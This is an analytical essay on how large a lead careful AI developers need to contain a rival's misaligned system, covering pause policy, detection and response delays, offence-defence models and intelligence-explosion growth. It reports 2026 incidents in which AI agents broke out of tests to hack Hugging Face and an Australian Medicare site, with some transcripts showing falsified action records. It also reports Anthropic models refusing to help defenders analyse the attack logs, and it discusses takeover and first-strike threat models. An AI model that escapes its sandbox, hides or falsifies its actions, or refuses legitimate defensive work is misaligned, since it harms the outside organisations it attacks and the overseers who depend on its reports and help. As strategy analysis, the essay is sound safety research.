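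If this picture is right, the period that needs the most lead time begins shortly after the handoff. A leader that used its entire lead to make its first systems trustworthy would have none left for this period. In an essay on capability restraint (holding back the development of more powerful AI), Carlsmith says he thinks developers should have to meet safety standards again at each new level of ability, and he warns against imagining a single pause that solves the problem for good.

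Whether the tax falls depends partly on AI systems learning to reason well about questions that nobody can quickly test. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author of the scenario agrees that making AI systems philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to train systems to write code and do AI research than to train them in this kind of judgement. Redwood Research's essay recommends working on it directly, because weaker systems would then be good enough for the handoff. The leader could stop scaling earlier, with more of its lead left and less risk of scheming.

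### What else a pause costs

Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", which means slowing down while staying in front, from dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even though others will pull ahead. A company burning its lead can slow down only for as long as the lead lasts, and the lead may be short if every company is racing to get one. Dropping out doesn't remove the danger from companies that continue, though the company that drops out can still publish safety research for them. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider this option, but they doubt that chief executives would allow it.

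Even without competitors, a pause would delay whatever good safe AI could do. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a six-month pause would leave about 0.4% of people to die and add about 0.05 percentage points of existential risk. The pause would be worth it if it reduced the danger from misaligned AI by more than that, which he thinks is easy to achieve, at least for the first few years. For a leader with a few months to spare, then, the main drawback of a pause is that it uses up the lead.

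The pressure to race may also be weaker than it looks. In Carlsmith's example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if the other country does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the other country rushes, you have good reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you may well prefer to hold back too. Both racing and restraint can then be stable, and which one happens depends largely on what each country expects the other to do.

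This helps only if both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a developer who doesn't believe in it may race no matter what others do. A careful developer facing such a rival cannot rely on mutual restraint and would need someone to enforce the limits. Enforcement may concentrate power over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian governments gain ground. A company that slows down on its own mostly avoids these risks.

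### When a pause depends on the lead

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has made the size of its lead part of its safety rules. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy set out the safeguards each level of capability would require. Under that policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

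That changed in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A pause now depends on Anthropic having a significant lead. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, still contains the appendix.

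*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author had pushed for the change, argues that the change was smaller than it seemed. The author writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author also accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that it had firmly promised to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary.

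A good argument for the condition is that a company seven weeks ahead that paused for six months would be behind for most of the pause and could do little to contain a rival's system. But the condition also removes the promise when people might most want it, in a close race between companies whose systems are becoming dangerous. Leads at the frontier are short enough that a leading company may often be in such a race.

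A rule like this also depends on how the company measures its lead. When its lead in time shrinks while its lead in capability grows, the choice of measure could determine whether the company pauses.

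## How long it takes to detect a dangerous system and respond

The months left over after a careful developer has made its own systems trustworthy still have to cover two delays. The detection delay starts when a rival's system becomes dangerous and ends when somebody able to act knows about it. The response delay is the time from then until the action takes effect, for example until engineers shut the system down or repair the software it was attacking. The defenders are in time only if

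detection delay + response delay < catch-up time or time to irreversible harm, whichever is shorter.

Irreversible harm may come first, because even a system weaker than the defenders' could, for example, help somebody release a new virus.

### The deadline for a leader six months ahead

In the six-month example, the follower catches up six months after the leader stops scaling. If a response takes one month, the leader has five months to detect the danger, or one month if it has already spent four on safety work. This deadline applies while the leader is paused or scaling more slowly than its rival. If the leader resumes scaling at the rival's speed, it keeps whatever gap remains, and then only the deadline for irreversible harm matters.

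Diffusion, which that example leaves out, changes the sum. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a treaty under which two countries stop improving their AI systems and the follower then secretly starts again. The leader must discover this and restart before the follower reaches the frozen frontier. The follower gains a fixed amount each month from its own research, a, and also closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, by learning from the leader. The second source dries up as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. The time it needs is

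catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is close to zero, a six-month lag gives a six-month catch-up time, as in the simple example. If u is about 3.9, so that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the same lag gives 12 months. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up as systems improve, the share needed for 12 months is 81%. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project as an assumption and calculated the share from it, so the model does not show that a six-month lag would actually give a year. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

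Defenders have less time to detect and respond the longer a pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips and a follower that breaks the treaty later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Defenders who need ten months to detect and respond would have enough time at the start but not a year later.

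The leader also cannot count on a fixed detection delay. Gan treats discoveries as arriving at random at a steady rate, so the chance that a secret project is still undetected after w months is e^(−w/d), where d is the average time to discovery. If the leader has five months and discovery takes five months on average, it has a 37% chance of missing the project. To have a 90% chance of finding the project within five months, it needs an average discovery time of about 2.2 months. To have the same chance within one month, it needs an average of about 13 days.

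Gan's treaty can work with much weaker monitoring because it only has to make cheating unattractive. With the payoffs he assumes, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That standard is too low for containment, because nobody can deter a company from accidentally losing control of a system.

### Detection delays in 2026

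In 2026, AI systems at two leading companies broke into other organisations' computers during testing or training, and the dates give some idea of how long it takes to discover such break-ins.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known action | 11 July | 18 June | April |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | by 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
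| Public learned of the developer's role | 21 July | late September | 30 July |

The shortest delay was nine days. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. A monitoring alert on 19 July led to an investigation that linked the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day. Hugging Face had detected the attack without OpenAI's help and ended it within two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

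Nine days may be an undercount. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same series of tests. Staff traced it to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The alert came promptly, but identification took 23 days from then. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports a senator's claim that OpenAI knew of rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. METR, an AI evaluation organisation that reviewed the incident, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew.

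The Medicare case took far longer, with OpenAI needing up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics site belonging to Australia's public health insurer on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, according to documents released to parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

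At Anthropic, the earliest incidents went unnoticed for roughly three months, but finding them took about a day once the company looked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. The company began searching its records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

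Part of these delays was time taken to disclose an incident rather than to detect it. That distinction matters less to a careful developer elsewhere than to the company that lost control, because the outside developer usually can't see its rival's records and learns of the danger only when the rival or a victim discloses it. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, which an outside developer would want to know before choosing a response.

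If incidents were disclosed at a steady random rate with that median, about 22% would still be secret after five months. The true share could be higher, because counts of public incidents leave out those that nobody found or reported.

All three cases fit within the six months in the example. But the Medicare case lasted 88 days, including the five days the Australian government took to close the site, so it would not fit into the two months left after a four-month safety pause. If the deadline is irreversible harm, detection in the Hugging Face case also came too late. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the attackers had time to do whatever they could in two or three days.

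### How far these cases apply to a hostile system

None of these systems was trying to take over anything. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a by-product of its agents trying to solve their tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A system that was trying to stay hidden might take much longer to find. There are already small signs of concealment. METR found falsified records of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. But a system seeking power would have to acquire computers and money, and each step would give somebody a chance to notice. The 2026 cases don't show which effect would be larger.

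The cases also come from companies that call themselves careful. Both searched their old records and published what they found. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which uses about 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age. A reckless developer might keep poorer records, not pay for a search, or not publish the results.

However, better monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. After OpenAI began monitoring its models in real time during tests, it reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. A careful developer could press its rivals to adopt the same monitoring but cannot install it for them.

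### Shutting a system down

OpenAI took more than a week to finish switching off one of its own systems. It began containing the agents on 20 July and by 23 July had reports that all work involving that family of models had been shut down. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI owned the models and controlled the computers they ran on. A rival company would not, so it would have to persuade the owner, obtain a government order or attack the computers itself.

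The Australian response took more than five days. OpenAI's email reached a government inbox at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. They began testing the reported flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the site offline that evening. AI could have read the email at once and might have confirmed the flaw within hours. The executives who agreed to close the site would still have needed time to decide, unless they had authorised someone beforehand to close it.

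Defenders also need AI systems that won't refuse to help. Tom's Hardware reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face because its records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model without that restriction. Safeguards against misuse can slow a response if nobody has arranged exceptions for defenders in advance.

### Installing software patches

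When defenders cannot reach the attacking system, they can repair the software it exploits. Writing the repair often takes less time than the other steps. OpenAI took no more than two days to fix the flaws its agents had used in early July. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents began getting out through a different flaw the next day.

Installing a repair everywhere takes much longer. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. WannaCry, a program that spread by exploiting that flaw, struck 59 days later, on 12 May, and infected hundreds of thousands of computers that still lacked the fix. A 2021 directive gave American civilian agencies two weeks, by default, to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using, and few other organisations face even that requirement.

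AI can help people find software flaws and write and test patches faster, and it could install many patches automatically. It can do less for a hospital scanner that staff cannot switch off during the day, or for an old machine whose maker no longer supports it. Their owners need spare or replacement equipment, which AI cannot supply by working faster. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so whether faster patching favours defenders depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence.

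### Producing vaccines

If a misaligned system helped to spread a new disease, the response would be much slower. In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of the discovery of a pandemic threat. Britain was the first country to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set for mumps, was about four years.

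| Step in 2020 | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From genetic sequence to first volunteer | 11 January to 16 March | 65 |
| Early trials and preparation for large ones | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, to first results | 27 July to 9 November | 105 |
| Review, to first authorisation | 9 November to 2 December | 23 |

AI could save little time on vaccine design, because Moderna settled on its design two days after the virus's sequence came out. AI might save more by planning trials, recruiting volunteers and analysing results. But the large trial alone lasted longer than 100 days, much of it spent waiting. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart and counted infections from a week after the second, so volunteers contributed no evidence for their first four weeks. The company then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Meeting the 100-day target therefore depends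 on work done before an outbreak, such as testing vaccines against related viruses, and on regulators accepting earlier evidence.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally, predicting that AI will speed up fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, much more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Institutional rules can also cause delays. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Governments could change that rule before an emergency, but vaccine trials would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

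After a vaccine is authorised, factories still have to make the doses and clinics have to give them. COVID-19 vaccines did not reach half of the world's people until late 2021. Even without that delay, the COVID-19 timetable of nearly 11 months is longer than a six-month lead. A 100-day vaccine would fit within six months only if defenders detected the threat within about 83 days, and it would take too long if a four-month safety pause left only two months.

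## How much stronger the defenders must be

Defenders who respond in time can still lose if their systems are too weak. How strong those systems must be depends on the offence-defence balance, about which researchers disagree widely. Some think a simple majority of resources would be enough, while others think no advantage would be once a hostile system is loose. Nobody has fought such a contest, so the evidence consists of arguments, analogies and toy models.

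### When defenders can use the attacker's methods

An influential argument for the optimistic view comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people whose AI systems do what they intend control the other 99%. The argument then has four steps:

1. Divide the 99% into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI.
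2. For any strategy the misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, each group has a similar strategy that would gain it about as much influence.
3. If all 100 players do equally well, each can expect about 1% of the influence.
4. Together, the 99 groups therefore keep about 99% of it.

The second step is the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, if the misaligned system makes money by trading shares, a group of people can use their own system to trade shares and keep the profits. The influence they gain has to be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it.

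The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a method that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use the same method. The argument requires only that an equally good strategy exists, so nobody has to watch an opponent and copy it. Christiano builds on work by Jessica Taylor about coalitions in games where the players divide a fixed total. Her proofs cover only narrow cases, so they support his argument mostly by analogy.

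If the assumption holds, careful developers do not need a large lead. They and their allies only need to hold most of the resources when the misaligned system appears, because they will keep roughly the share they start with.

For this to work, the defenders' systems must be aligned, about as capable for their resources as the attacker's, and free to use the same methods. Players must also be able to gain or lose shares but not eliminate one another. Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

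The lead defenders need depends partly on the safety tax, the performance a system loses by being made safe. Suppose a safe system gets half as much out of each unit of resources as an unsafe one. Defenders with 99% of the resources would still have about 98% of the effective strength, but defenders with 60% would have only about 43%. The tax therefore matters much more when the two sides are close in resources than when the defenders are far ahead.

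Other exceptions could hurt even a large majority. A misaligned system could start wars, pandemics or food shortages, which would harm people far more than they would harm it. People might also fail to coordinate, while a single system could act as one. If people care less than the system does about the distant future, they will spend resources now that it would invest. Christiano thinks this last problem would give misaligned AI only a one-time advantage. In the discussion below his essay, he adds that some people may hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time.

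In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai argues that the assumption conflicts with a common approach to safety, in which developers try to build systems that respect their users' wishes and accept correction. Users may fail to understand a subtle strategy, and a system that defers to them could not use it, while a misaligned rival could. Christiano replies that users can ask for something broad, such as influence they can use later, and leave the details to a system that knows everything a misaligned one would know. Wei Dai objects that Christiano seems to rely on narrow wishes when he argues that such a system is safe and on broad ones when he argues that it can compete.

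This disagreement affects how large a lead careful developers need. Wei Dai thinks that if defenders cannot match the attacker's strategies, it would make more sense to seek an advantage big enough to stop misaligned systems from arising, or to get governments to do so together.

### First strikes

Critics say the argument ignores attacks that would end the contest outright. One critic estimates that, with today's technology, a hostile system or a group using one would have a high chance of victory with just 0.25% of the world's resources, even though the defenders would have about 400 times as much. The figure is the critic's judgement, with no calculation behind it, but an attacker that needed a much larger share could still defeat better-resourced defenders if it could strike first and kill nearly everyone.

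Defenders of the strategy-stealing argument can answer that it requires only that people also have the option of striking first. But people can use that option only if they know there is a system to strike. A system with 0.25% of the world's resources would have good reason to hide until it was ready, and by the time people saw its strategy, it would be too late to copy it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a system with 1% of the resources has a probability q of eliminating everyone else, the defenders' expected share is

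99% × (1 − q).

With q at 10%, the defenders can expect to keep about 89%. With q at 50%, they keep about half on average, but the actual outcome is either almost everything or nothing. Extra resources help only if they make the strike less likely to succeed.

Some people doubt that a strike could succeed. They argue that few methods could reliably kill even a tenth of humanity, and that repeating a method works less well each time. During a pandemic, for instance, survivors would isolate themselves and armies would protect food and water supplies. Others reply that an attacker could combine methods, perhaps by causing blackouts that stop factories from making protective equipment.

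### Why a stronger defender might still fail

Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) are systems about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, even if the good ones were powerful. He thinks offence has the advantage, people would not trust the good systems enough, and the defenders would have too few resources. He also argues that the defenders may need to prevent bad systems from being built at all, because responding afterwards would be too late.

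Destruction is often easier than protection because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attacker tries once against each of 100 targets, and each defence holds 99% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that every defence holds is only 37%. To raise it to 90%, the defenders would have to cut the failure rate of each defence about tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, even though the attacker does nothing different.

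Lack of trust in AI systems could keep the defenders from using their full strength. To protect a power grid, an AI system would need access to the computers that run it, to find weaknesses and repair them before an attacker could use them. It would need similar access to protect military drones or the radar stations that warn of a nuclear attack. The people in charge would have good reason to hesitate, since a misaligned system with that access would be extremely dangerous. An attacker would not need their permission, because it could break in, or trick or bribe somebody who already had access.

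A careful developer's caution may be what allows it to build a trustworthy system. But if that system proposes improving itself rapidly, or breaking into every data centre in the world to look for rivals, the same caution will probably lead the company to refuse. The company might then use its system for cancer research for several more months while the reckless developer finishes its own.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers three extreme measures that might:

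- forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI
- using friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction to defend against bad ones
- building a massive defence against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe.

He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these measures, because safe and sufficiently powerful systems are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and mistakes could be disastrous.

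More optimistic people reply that a one-year head start could be enough. An aligned system that kept improving might develop much better technology, including defences against biological and nuclear weapons, before a rival appeared. It could also claim resources in space without entering another country's territory, so that no follower would ever catch up. Both sides could agree that such a system would be strong enough. Much of the disagreement is over whether its developer would let it do these things.

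Sharing a safe design with rivals could make such measures unnecessary, but this becomes less likely to work as the number of developers grows, because any one of them might refuse it. If 12 developers each had a 90% chance of accepting the design, the chance that all would accept would be 28%. The less computing power AGI needs, the more developers there will be.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects good AI systems to defeat rogue ones. He predicts that many developers will build intelligent systems gradually and that some will make theirs safe. If another developer's system goes rogue, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, people can then use "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

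Part of LeCun's argument is that good people will have more powerful AI because they are much more numerous and better funded than bad actors. He said this in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet, and made a similar point in reply to Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, in remarks that Global News reported.

LeCun doesn't think the defenders need to be far ahead. He expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody will have a long lead, and cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which others reproduced within three months. He claims that defenders with equally good systems will win if there are more of them. But while the quick spread of ideas would prevent any one reckless developer from gaining a huge advantage, it would also give all of them systems almost as good as the defenders'.

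His main example is propaganda. If a hostile government used AI to persuade voters, he says, the messages would first have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart as the government's AI and would block them like spam. In this case the defender stands between the attacker and the target, but in many other kinds of attack no defender is in that position.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers the claim that good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad ones. He points out that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AI will behave well. Even if most AIs behaved well, he is not sure they could defeat a rogue minority, because the rogue systems could choose the kind of attack that most favours the attacker.

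Bengio thinks biological weapons are a likely choice for an attacker, who could develop them in secret and release them all at once. The disease would then spread while defenders looked for a cure. Armies rarely use such weapons because it is hard to keep them from harming their own side, but that would not deter a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Bengio doesn't say that the defenders would certainly lose, and he thinks they should try to develop countermeasures. His reply shows that having more good AIs is not enough unless their numbers help against the attack they face.

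### How well defenders combine

How much numbers help also depends on how well the defenders work together. An online essay, *“Redundant” AI alignment*, sets out a simple model. People create several AI systems, each with some level of capability, and one of them goes rogue. The others shut it down if their combined capability is greater than its own. For M defenders that each have capability X, the combined capability is

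X × M^(1 − c),

where c is the cost of coordinating. If c is 0, the defenders cooperate perfectly and their capabilities add up. If c is 1, any number of them can do no more than one could do alone.

Suppose the rogue system has capability 10 and each defender has capability 6. If c is 0.5, two defenders have a combined capability of 6 × √2, or about 8.5, and lose. Three have 6 × √3, or about 10.4, and win. If c is 1, their combined capability stays at 6 however many defenders there are, so they cannot win.

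The essay also allows for attack being easier than defence, by multiplying the defenders' combined capability by a number, a. If a is 0.5, defenders need twice the rogue's capability to stop it. They win if

M > (R / (a × X))^(1 / (1 − c)),

where R is the rogue system's capability. The table applies this formula to the same example. The resource ratios compare the defenders' total capability, before any coordination losses, with the rogue's.

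| Coordination cost c | Defenders needed, a = 1 | Resource ratio | Defenders needed, a = 0.5 | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 4 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 5 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.8 to 1 | 12 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 4.8 to 1 | 124 | 74 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 166 | 100 to 1 | about 170,000 | about 100,000 to 1 |
| 1 | never enough | none | never enough | none |

A twofold advantage for the attacker doubles the number of defenders needed when coordination is easy, but multiplies it by 15 or even 1,000 when coordination is hard. Small disagreements about the attacker's advantage can therefore lead to very different estimates of the resources needed for defence.

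The quality of the defenders matters more than their number. Making each defender twice as capable cuts the number needed to a quarter at c = 0.5 and to a sixteenth at c = 0.75. This favours a careful developer with a real capability lead over a large alliance of companies with weaker systems. Adding a weak defender can make the team weaker. If a fourth defender of capability 1 joined the three of capability 6 at c = 0.5, the team's strength would fall from 10.4 to 9.5, and it would lose. The essay assumes that defenders choose the best team, so they would leave the weak one out.

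Nobody knows the values of a and c. The essay treats every value of c between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It uses a range of values for a with a midpoint of about 0.37, because a rogue system can hide its plans until the best moment to act. At that midpoint, defenders need about 2.7 times the rogue's capability to stop it. If capability doubled every 4.7 months, as the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has, a single defending system would need a lead of nearly seven months. However, there is no evidence that capability, as the essay measures it, grows at the same rate as task length.

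The essay also reports simulations of groups of systems whose chance of going rogue averaged about 5%. When the systems had fairly similar capabilities, the chance of a catastrophe was at most 15% with ten systems, with 95% confidence, and at most 1% with 200. After a longer period of improvement, when the strongest systems had pulled far ahead of the rest, a chance above 10% remained quite likely even with 200. In this model, adding defenders helps most early on. Later, the strongest system may be more powerful than all the others together, and the outcome then depends on whether that system is trustworthy.

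These results assume that the systems' capabilities are independent and that rogue systems do not help one another. Copies of the same model would probably share its flaws. If one copy went rogue because of a goal its developer had not noticed, the copies sent to stop it might have the same goal.

### A defender that has to obey the law

A defending system may be strong enough to stop a rogue one and still not be legally allowed to. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) point out that an AI that does what its owner intends will normally have to obey the law, because its owner does, whereas an attacker can break into computers, steal money and manipulate people.

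The paper compares the powers that different organisations could give a defending system. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere. A police AI could act only after a crime, and only within its own country. It would have no grounds to stop a rogue system that gained power legally, for instance through persuasion. An army could act abroad, but that could start a war, and it normally could not act against its own country's citizens. A secret service would have more freedom, but other countries might retaliate if they discovered what it had done.

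Containment would be easier if the owner of the rogue system agreed to shut it down. But a reckless developer may not believe its system is dangerous, or may even want it to take power. The defenders might then have to wait until the system broke a law before acting.

In the coordination model, legal limits would act like a loss of capability. If they cut each defender's capability from 6 to 3, stopping the rogue system at c = 0.5 would take 12 defenders instead of 3. Barten and Martin note that a lawful defender also has advantages, such as public trust, help from the authorities, and legal access to money and staff. Governments could give defending systems wider powers in advance, but those powers could threaten people, and it may be hard to win support for them before the public understands the danger from rogue systems.

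### From cyber conflict to biology and physical attack

The ratios these arguments imply differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Argument | Resource advantage the defenders need | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | No fixed amount; they keep about the share they start with | Defenders can match any strategy |
| LeCun | A little more than 1 to 1, with equally good systems | Greater numbers decide the contest |
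| Coordination model, c = 0.5 | 1.8 to 1, or 7.2 to 1 if a = 0.5 | Defenders cooperate moderately well |
| Coordination model, c = 0.9 | 100 to 1, or about 100,000 to 1 if a = 0.5 | Defenders cooperate badly |
| The 0.25% objection | More than 400 to 1 | The attacker can strike first |
| Byrnes | In many scenarios, no amount is enough | The attacker is already loose |

Some of this variation arises because people have different kinds of attack in mind. Barten and Martin judge that attackers have a moderate advantage in hacking and a strong one in biology, and that the balance in physical conflict depends on the circumstances. They describe these judgements as speculative, and they wrote part of their analysis with AI. They argue that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in any one area that is sufficient for a takeover. Defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources could still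 lose if they needed 400 times as much in biology, even if they needed only twice as much in cyber conflict.

In cyber conflict, extra AI systems can do useful work almost immediately. Defenders can use them to search their own software for flaws with the same tools that attackers use. One repair protects every computer that installs it, although installing repairs takes time. Defenders can learn something about their advantage in cyber conflict from measurements of how far followers trail in hacking tasks, but very little about their advantage in other areas.

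In biology, the slow pace of vaccine trials limits what extra AI systems can add. A virus also copies itself, so infecting a million people takes an attacker little more effort than infecting a thousand, while defenders have to protect people one by one. Even a large advantage in AI might therefore make little difference after a release, which would put the coordination cost close to 1. Defenders can do more before a release by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which doesn't require advanced AI, watching for unusual diseases, and preparing factories to make treatments quickly.

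Physical conflict may be closer to Christiano's picture. Drones, factories and power stations take time and materials to build, so if defenders control 99% of them, a rogue system would find it hard to catch up unnoticed. But if the system could take control of the defenders' drones by hacking them, it might not have to build its own, and the defenders' advantage in machines could become the attacker's. The balance in cyber conflict would then decide the physical conflict too.

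## How fast self-improvement can erase the lead

Defenders who can contain a reckless developer's system when it appears may not be able to contain it three months later, because it may be improving itself. In a software intelligence explosion, better AI software gives its owner more and better automated researchers, which improve the software again. The careful developers' systems can improve themselves too, so self-improvement does not automatically favour the reckless developer.

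### The growth law

Economists analyse this loop with a formula they already used for ordinary inventions. Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. Let R be research effort. The standard formula, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use as their starting point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is

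increase in A per month = R^λ × A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, R^λ / A^β. For growth to stay steady, each doubling of R has to bring λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r.

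While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more staff or buy more chips. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if r is greater than 1. Then one doubling of software efficiency leads to more than one further doubling, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

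The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, which is roughly the pace if efficiency triples every year, and that researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1). Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement.

| Return to research r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38 months | 197 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 80 months |
| 1.2 | 2.8 months | 50 months |
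| 1.9 | 13 days | 28 months |

The last two rows span the published estimates that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They report that Ho and Whitfill, using historical data on three subfields of AI, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

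Cunningham and colleagues use a lower figure. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency, about threefold a year, by the growth rate of research effort, also about threefold, and get 1, which is the dividing line. The result is sensitive to both inputs. A 2026 estimate for the entire development process puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would give 2.1 by the same method. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return could be below 1.

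Companies could narrow the range by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on agents.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company's AI researchers multiplied a hundredfold, it would still have the same number of chips for testing their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing power on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and on training that did not feed directly into a public model.

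Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen. If researchers can test an idea on a small model to predict how it will behave on a large one, an explosion may be possible. Researchers already extrapolate from very small scales, but nobody knows how far the method extends. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

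More chips also contribute directly to today's progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, training efficiency threefold, and improvements made after training perhaps threefold. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for about 40% of this growth. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast as it does now to keep the overall pace.

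A training run also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest models. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or use better methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. If long runs remain necessary, a follower seven weeks behind cannot train a new large model before the leader advances further, and the leader cannot greatly extend its lead in a few weeks either.

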